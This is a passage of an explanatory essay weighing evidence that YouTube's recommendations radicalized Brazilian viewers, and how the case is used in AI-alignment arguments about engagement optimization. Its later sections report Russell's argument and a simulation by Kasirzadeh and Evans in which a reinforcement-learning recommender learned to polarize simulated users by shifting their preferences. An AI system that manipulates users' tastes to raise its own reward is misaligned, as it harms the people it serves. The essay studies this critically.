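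Viewing also correlated with attitudes that people had expressed in a survey two years earlier. The researchers' model predicts that someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism, a measure of resentment toward women, would watch about five seconds of extremist videos a week, while someone with the highest score would watch 51 minutes. Racial resentment showed a similar pattern when the researchers analyzed it separately.

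Chen and colleagues counted a "rabbit hole" when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel while not subscribed to that channel or any other of its type. This happened to 3 percent of participants and in 0.01 percent of video visits. The strict definition leaves out existing subscribers, even if a recommendation had led them to subscribe. The researchers acknowledge that YouTube may have radicalized susceptible people before 2019, perhaps even before the survey that measured their resentment. Because the study began in 2020, it would have recorded these people as loyal subscribers who already had strong views, and it did find viewers like that.

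### Experiments with bots and with people

To show that recommendations caused someone to watch a video, researchers need to know what that person would have watched without them. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues approached this by giving real people's viewing histories to automated accounts. They thought the automated accounts in earlier studies had watched far more extreme material than any real user does. Their bots copied 125 histories, 93 of them from people whose news viewing leaned heavily to the far right.

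Four bots watched the first 60 videos in each history. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. Of the other three, one always took the top recommendation beside the video, one picked at random from the same sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers then subtracted one result from the other:

preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

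A positive number means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. The average was positive under all three rules, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another test, bots switched from far-right videos to mostly centrist ones. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage.

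Heavy partisans, then, chose videos more partisan than their average recommendation. The experiment does not show how they became heavy partisans. Each viewing history came from someone who had used YouTube with its recommendations switched on, perhaps for years, so what the researchers call preference may include tastes that earlier recommendations helped to form. A bot that picks at random also differs from a person who scans the same list for the angriest title, which can appear even in a list that is moderate on average. Hosseinmardi and colleagues apply their finding only to YouTube after 2019, because outsiders cannot rebuild the older system.

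Unlike these studies, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) measured whether recommendations changed people's opinions. For *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, they built a site that looked like YouTube and carried real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After a starting video, participants chose from four recommendations at a time and watched up to five videos in all. Some got recommendations that mostly shared the slant of the last video, while others got an equal mix of both sides. The researchers surveyed participants a week beforehand and again afterwards.

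An earlier version of the study reported three experiments with 7,851 people. Slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their views on policy. The effects were again limited in the version published in 2025, which had four experiments and nearly 9,000 participants.

The result does not depend on the 2019 changes, because the researchers set the slant themselves and made it stronger than YouTube's own. It is good evidence that people can watch more partisan videos without becoming more partisan. But five videos is little exposure, and American adults have been hearing arguments about guns for years, whereas Dominguez was a teenager watching a two-hour film about a dictatorship that had ended before he was born. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on especially susceptible people.

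### Supply and demand

In 2019, the political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips proposed that supply and demand, rather than recommendations, built far-right audiences on YouTube. As Ledwich and Zaitsev summarize their argument, people were becoming more radical for reasons outside YouTube, and this encouraged creators to make more radical videos. Munger and Phillips rejected the idea that a video passes on radical views like a "zombie bite".

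The explanation fits Brazil, where recession and scandal had created demand and groups such as Movimento Brasil Livre were well organized to meet it. But recommendations could still have played a part. A guitar student cannot search for a political channel he has never heard of, so he may discover it through a recommendation.

Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, examined the direction of influence. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how far they would support illegal or violent action for their beliefs on subjects such as abortion and vaccines. They compared a year of YouTube viewing by 52 people whose answers became much more extreme with that of 286 people whose answers changed little.

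The 52 watched videos with 6.8 percent more angry language and 13 percent more grievance language. But their exposure to angry language fell by roughly 30 percent between the first and last quarters of the year, while the other group's rose. This fits better with people who were already watching angry videos when the year began than with people who moved steadily toward angrier ones.

The researchers also tested whether the language that channels published on one day helped to predict the language people heard over the next few days, beyond what their earlier viewing already predicted, and then ran the same test in reverse. This test, known as Granger causality, shows only whether one series helps to forecast the other. Among the 52, publishing predicted viewing for the language of anger, power and outside groups, but viewing predicted publishing only for anger. Publishing therefore seemed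 to lead viewing more often than it followed, which gives little support to the idea that creators mainly follow their audiences.

But this is weak evidence. News events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine affected both what channels published and what people watched, and news channels, including CNN and Fox, made up 70 percent of the channels that the 52 favoured. Chandio and Nithyanand report 24 of these tests. Six gave significant results, and chance alone would produce at least one. They also did not record recommendations, so viewers might have found a new angry video through a subscription, a link or YouTube's suggestion.

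### Brazil and the missing records

Very little of this research covers Brazil. The closest is an audit of the 2022 election by Santini and colleagues at NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems*, they simulated new users and found that YouTube favoured right-wing media outlets over left-wing ones with similar content. They did not use a random sample, so it is hard to say how large this bias was across YouTube. But they found it after YouTube had extended its demotion of borderline videos to Brazil, which is a reason not to assume that reassuring American results apply there.

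A French audit provides another reason. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) sent browsers with no history to YouTube's French news section more than 12,000 times during the 2022 presidential campaign. Ledwich and Zaitsev's anonymous American visitor had mostly seen mainstream news, but the French section gave little prominence to press and radio outlets and, among political figures, disproportionate prominence to the far left and far right. Candidates from both camps won large votes that year, so some of that prominence may reflect their popularity.

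The Nielsen panel is probably the most important evidence on the Times's claim because it covers the right years. It makes it hard to defend the general theory that YouTube's software reliably moves ordinary viewers toward the extremes. It is much weaker evidence about Brazil, which was going through a political collapse that the United States was not, and it excluded viewing on phones. Averages can also obscure cases like Martins's. Even if only 3 percent of users took such a path, that would be many people in a country as large as Brazil.

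A direct test would need records of what YouTube recommended to Brazilians between 2016 and 2018 and what they then watched. Outsiders cannot reconstruct those recommendations now, and new audits have become harder too. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) note in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* that YouTube's programming interface, through which other software can request data, no longer offers the functions that made studies like Ribeiro's possible. Researchers can still send automated browsers to the site, as the French team did, but these record only what YouTube recommends on the day they visit.

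## How the case is used in arguments about engagement optimization

Despite gaps in the record, writers have used Brazil to illustrate the general argument that software built to maximize something measurable, such as watch time, can cause unintended harm because the measure is only a stand-in for what people value. A familiar example is engagement optimization, which means choosing content because people will probably click on it, watch it or react to it.

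In a hypothetical example, video A has a 40 percent chance of holding a viewer for 5 minutes, an average of 2 minutes per showing. Video B has a 25 percent chance of holding a viewer for 12 minutes, an average of 3. A system that ranks by expected watch time puts B first, even if A is a doctor's advice about Zika and B is a false warning about larvicide. The designers could deduct minutes for the harm done each time someone watches B, but B would fall below A only if they put that harm at more than 4 minutes, since 0.25 × (12 − 4) = 2. To set the deduction, someone has to know that B is false and judge how much harm it does, and neither can be determined from watch time.

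AI safety researchers treat engagement optimization as a value alignment problem. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) defines value alignment as getting an AI system to act in line with the values of those it acts for. For a recommender, these include its users, its designers and society, whose interests can differ. For example, a video promoting a bogus cure can fascinate a parent and earn the company money while a child goes untreated.

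Writers who cite Brazil in arguments about engagement optimization often conflate three claims: that the recommendation system's objective ignores harm, that the system changes what users want, and that it changes what creators make. The Brazilian evidence supports some of these claims much better than others.

### Who cites Brazil, and who does not

The argument predates the article. In March 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Later that year, *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* cited recommenders that seemed to radicalize users as a reason to treat alignment as urgent. Fisher and Taub quoted Tufekci in their article, but the quotation in the NZ Herald text begins at "one of", omitting her "may be".

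The Times also quoted danah boyd, founder of the research institute Data & Society, who attributed the disruption in Brazil to YouTube's push for engagement and the revenue it brings. "This is happening everywhere," she said. Evidence from one country cannot support that claim, and the American viewing records count against it, at least for ordinary viewers.

Fisher and Taub's favourite example, which they gave on Reddit, was a viewer who watches a few bike races. YouTube soon offers the viewer a 20-bike pile-up, then more crashes, then doping scandals, then a video claiming to expose the real culprit. They said this does no harm in cycling, but the same pattern can be dangerous in politics or public health.

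Within days, Washington Monthly cited the case as a sign that platforms trying to maximize watch time could help make an extreme leader's version of reality seem normal. In AI and Faith's *Down the YouTube Rabbit Hole*, Tim Weinhold wrote that YouTube had helped Bolsonaro win "without thinking about it at all", simply by deploying an AI to maximize engagement and revenue. He added that AI had begun to "wreak havoc" before reaching human-level intelligence. This is the clearest version of the stand-in argument, but it assumes an effect on the election that the Times had not measured.

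Fisher wrote about the Brazil case again in his book *The Chaos Machine* (2022). He discussed it alongside Facebook's role in violence in countries such as Sri Lanka and Myanmar, and blamed the pursuit of engagement for both.

In *A Platform 'Weaponized'*, a New York University policy report, Barrett and Hendrix (2022) quoted the investigation about videos in which Bolsonaro falsely accused left-wing academics of plotting to distribute "gay kits" in schools. In their section on Brazil, they emphasized the reach that YouTube gave Bolsonaro and his supporters more than the platform's recommendations. They called social media an accelerant rather than the sole cause of democratic decline, which is easier to defend than the Times's headline.

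Other writers make the general argument without using the Brazilian investigation. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) relies on work by Alfano and colleagues for its claim that YouTube's pursuit of watch time promoted conspiracy theories. The best-known version in AI safety is in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell published two months after the article. His passage on social media mentions fascism, the European Union and NATO, but not Brazil.

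### Harm that the objective leaves out

The Zika case is the best Brazilian evidence that a recommendation system's objective can fail to account for harm. YouTube called the problem unintended, and nobody has suggested that its engineers wanted families to refuse larvicide. The claim also needs less proof than the political ones. It requires showing only that a false video sometimes ranks well because it holds attention, not that viewers are led to ever more extreme videos or change their politics.

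However, "unintended" is a weaker excuse once someone has warned of the problem. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Guillaume Chaslot noticed while he was an engineer at YouTube that divisive and extreme videos were driving up watch time. When he raised this with his team, he found little incentive to act, because colleagues feared that watch time would fall.

Fisher and Taub described a similar episode from their reporting on videos of children. YouTube told them that it would turn off recommendations for videos of young children, then reversed the decision shortly before publication, explaining that creators relied on recommendations for traffic. By then the company knew about the harm and was weighing it against other interests, so keeping the recommendations on was more a management decision than an unexpected effect of the algorithm.

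### Changing what users want

Russell makes the bolder claim that a system built to win clicks does best by changing people's preferences until they are easier to predict, rather than by showing them what they like. He wrote that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the software learns to move users toward such views.

Such a strategy is worthwhile only if the system counts later rewards as well as immediate ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that video B gets 3 minutes of viewing today and leaves the viewer unchanged, so tomorrow's recommendation also gets 3. Video C gets only 2 minutes today but changes the viewer's tastes so that tomorrow's recommendation gets 5. A system that counts only today's minutes shows B. If it also counts tomorrow's minutes, at nine-tenths the weight of today's, B scores 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 and C scores 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5,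 so the system shows C.

YouTube's 2016 ranking model, which estimated watch time separately for each showing of a video, is more like the system that shows B. Reinforce is closer to the one that shows C because it optimized for the long run, but the Brazilian evidence doesn't establish whether it worked that way in Brazil.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested the idea in a simulation. They used a standard learning algorithm to recommend political content to simulated users. Although it wasn't programmed to polarize them, it consistently learned to do so with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched the users' new views succeeded more often. The researchers had designed the users so that recommendations could change their tastes, so the result shows what such software may learn if real people respond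 this way, but not whether they do.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she likes politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The software has identical records for both, but an article on national politics would suit only Alice. Nando Moura's channel posed the same problem, since a teenager who opened one of his videos for the guitar left much the same record as one who came for the politics.

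According to CITRIS, a research institute at the University of California, a Berkeley-led team that included Russell also found that some recommenders shape preferences in potentially harmful ways. The team proposed a method for choosing algorithms that let a person's tastes develop more as they naturally would.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes but doubts that current ones do. It argues that changing people is hard, so a system would gain far less from it than from showing them what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them about something new. A recommender can gain from introducing a viewer to a channel with many follow-up videos without changing the viewer's underlying tastes.

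This distinction fits Maurício Martins's case well. He told Fisher and Taub that he would never have known what to search for on his own, so by his account YouTube introduced him to the videos. His politics apparently changed too, but the videos' arguments could have persuaded him once he was watching. His account can be explained without software that had learned to change him. The Brazilian case therefore supports Russell's claim much less than the simpler claim about ignored harm, and the experiments on American viewers found little change in attitudes.

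### Changing what creators make

The Brazilian testimony is more useful as evidence about creators. Fisher and Taub met activists and politicians who openly built their work around YouTube, and a right-wing YouTuber who spoke of looking for "cognitive triggers". Others said they used shocking claims and us-versus-them conflict to draw people in.

But Fisher and Taub thought that many creators were not trying to game the system. Their style happened to hold attention, so the system promoted them. An objective can therefore change the mix of content on a platform without changing any one person's work, because creators who suit it prosper and others give up or copy them. A study that looks for creators' day-to-day responses to their audiences, as Chandio and Nithyanand's did, could easily miss this slower process.

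Money may matter as much as recommendations. Barrett and Hendrix point out that YouTube shares advertising revenue with popular creators, so people can make a living from misinformation. The interviews do not separate the effects of recommendations, income, and the older habit among broadcasters and politicians of saying whatever draws a crowd.

### An experiment with changing rankings

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025) tested part of the mechanism on American participants. The topics were gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, participants saw ten news articles about one event, two from each of five political positions. They clicked on one article, then said whether they would like or share it.

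The researchers first showed 432 people the articles in random order to measure their habits. Moving an article up one place made a click 1.09 times as likely, so the top article is about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the bottom one, other things equal. People preferred articles that matched their own politics. Those at the political extremes liked or shared about half of what they opened, compared with 30 to 40 percent for everyone else.

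Another 1,534 people then used lists that changed in response to earlier participants' choices. In one version, everybody shared a single ranking and each click added one point to an article's popularity. In the other, left, centre and right each had their own ranking, and a click followed by a like or share earned 101 points:

points = 1 + 100 = 101

A person who liked an article therefore had a hundred times more influence on the list than one who only read it, and people at the extremes liked articles most often.

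Under the second version, clicks on extreme articles from a participant's own side rose by about 20 percent among both left- and right-leaning users, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news. People in the centre showed no significant change. Extreme-right articles moved up from an average position of 7.7 out of 10 in the shared ranking to 3.2 in the ranking for right-leaning users.

The experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues is good evidence that ranking rules alone can make people's reading more extreme, since the articles and the recruitment method stayed the same. It does not show that anyone's opinions changed, because they measured only clicks, likes and shares. Their ranking also gave an enormous bonus to likes and shares rather than rewarding watch time, and readers on both the left and the right moved toward the extremes, so the result does not explain why the right did so well in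 Brazil.

The researchers changed the bonus and the separate rankings together, but their simulations suggest that the separate rankings had the larger effect. Grouping people with others like themselves may therefore matter more than rewarding their strongest reactions. Centrists also chose articles matching their own position more reliably than people at the extremes did. This counts against Russell's premise that extreme users are the most predictable, although ten labelled articles are a poor substitute for a real platform.

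### Matching or manipulation

YouTube says that its system weighs other factors besides watch time and is not designed to favour any ideology. The claim about ideology is probably true, but the stand-in argument does not depend on any such design. The claim about other factors is a better reply, because surveys and other signals can bring the measure closer to what viewers value. They still would not catch every harm, since a parent who believes in a bogus cure may give a video promoting it five stars.

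Critics of the Times argue that a recommender does not manipulate viewers by efficiently connecting them with content. A Reddit user compared YouTube to a library robot that recommends *Mein Kampf* to someone who has already read every other Nazi book. Fisher and Taub replied that the robot was still responsible for its recommendation. They added that the library would hardly exist without YouTube, which pays creators and helps them find audiences.

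Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that a recommender has not made people's viewing more partisan if they would have watched equally partisan material without it. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, used the team's bot experiment to argue against regulation. She objected that politicians, academics and journalists often cite a radicalizing effect to justify more government control of platforms.

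Her objection is strong against laws based on the assumption that YouTube turns ordinary viewers into extremists, but it has little force on health. Someone who searches for "Zika" wants information about a disease. If a false video holds that person's attention, it is a successful match by the system's measure, even though it doesn't give the viewer the information they wanted.

### Regulating what platforms promote

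Asked on Reddit whether governments should regulate YouTube, Fisher and Taub said nobody had found a good answer. They thought the debate focused too much on which videos platforms should remove, when the greatest harms came from what algorithms promote. Companies control those algorithms and can rebuild them, so rules about promotion might be easier to write and apply. But Fisher and Taub expected resistance, because such rules would threaten the companies' business model.

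They also warned that any government would be tempted to use such rules for its own benefit. Brazil soon provided an example. In the autumn of 2021, Bolsonaro temporarily banned platforms from removing certain claims, including his own that only fraud could cost him re-election. Barrett and Hendrix report that the federal electoral court had targeted the incentive to make such videos that summer, leaving them online but ordering YouTube to suspend revenue-sharing payments to more than a dozen channels accused of election disinformation.

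US Senator Josh Hawley responded to Fisher and Taub's story about children with a bill to make YouTube turn off recommendations for videos of children. That August, the reporters said the bill did not seem to have advanced.

Switching off promotion for one kind of video is fairly simple, but a general limit on promotion is harder because every list puts something at the top, and a regulator would have to define a neutral list. In the invented example, a law could require the 4-minute deduction for harm, but officials would then decide which videos deserved it.

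Some AI researchers would rather use direct human judgments than a stand-in such as engagement. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform where volunteers compare two videos at a time and move a slider to show which one deserves wide recommendation. They can also rate each pair on qualities such as reliability. This measures something closer to value, but it requires many trustworthy volunteers, and a political movement could try to recruit its own supporters to take part, so the project verifies email addresses and limits each contributor's influence.

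Barrett and Hendrix instead proposed that YouTube disclose the criteria its algorithms use and how much each one counts, and that Congress let the Federal Trade Commission require platforms to release more data. This proposal best fits the evidence because it does not depend on proving that YouTube radicalized anyone. Platforms already run controlled experiments on their recommenders, as Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) note in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, but outsiders have little access to the results.

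Barrett and Hendrix also asked YouTube to give researchers random samples of its videos. A sample from Brazil would have given the Harvard team the baseline that its crawl lacked.
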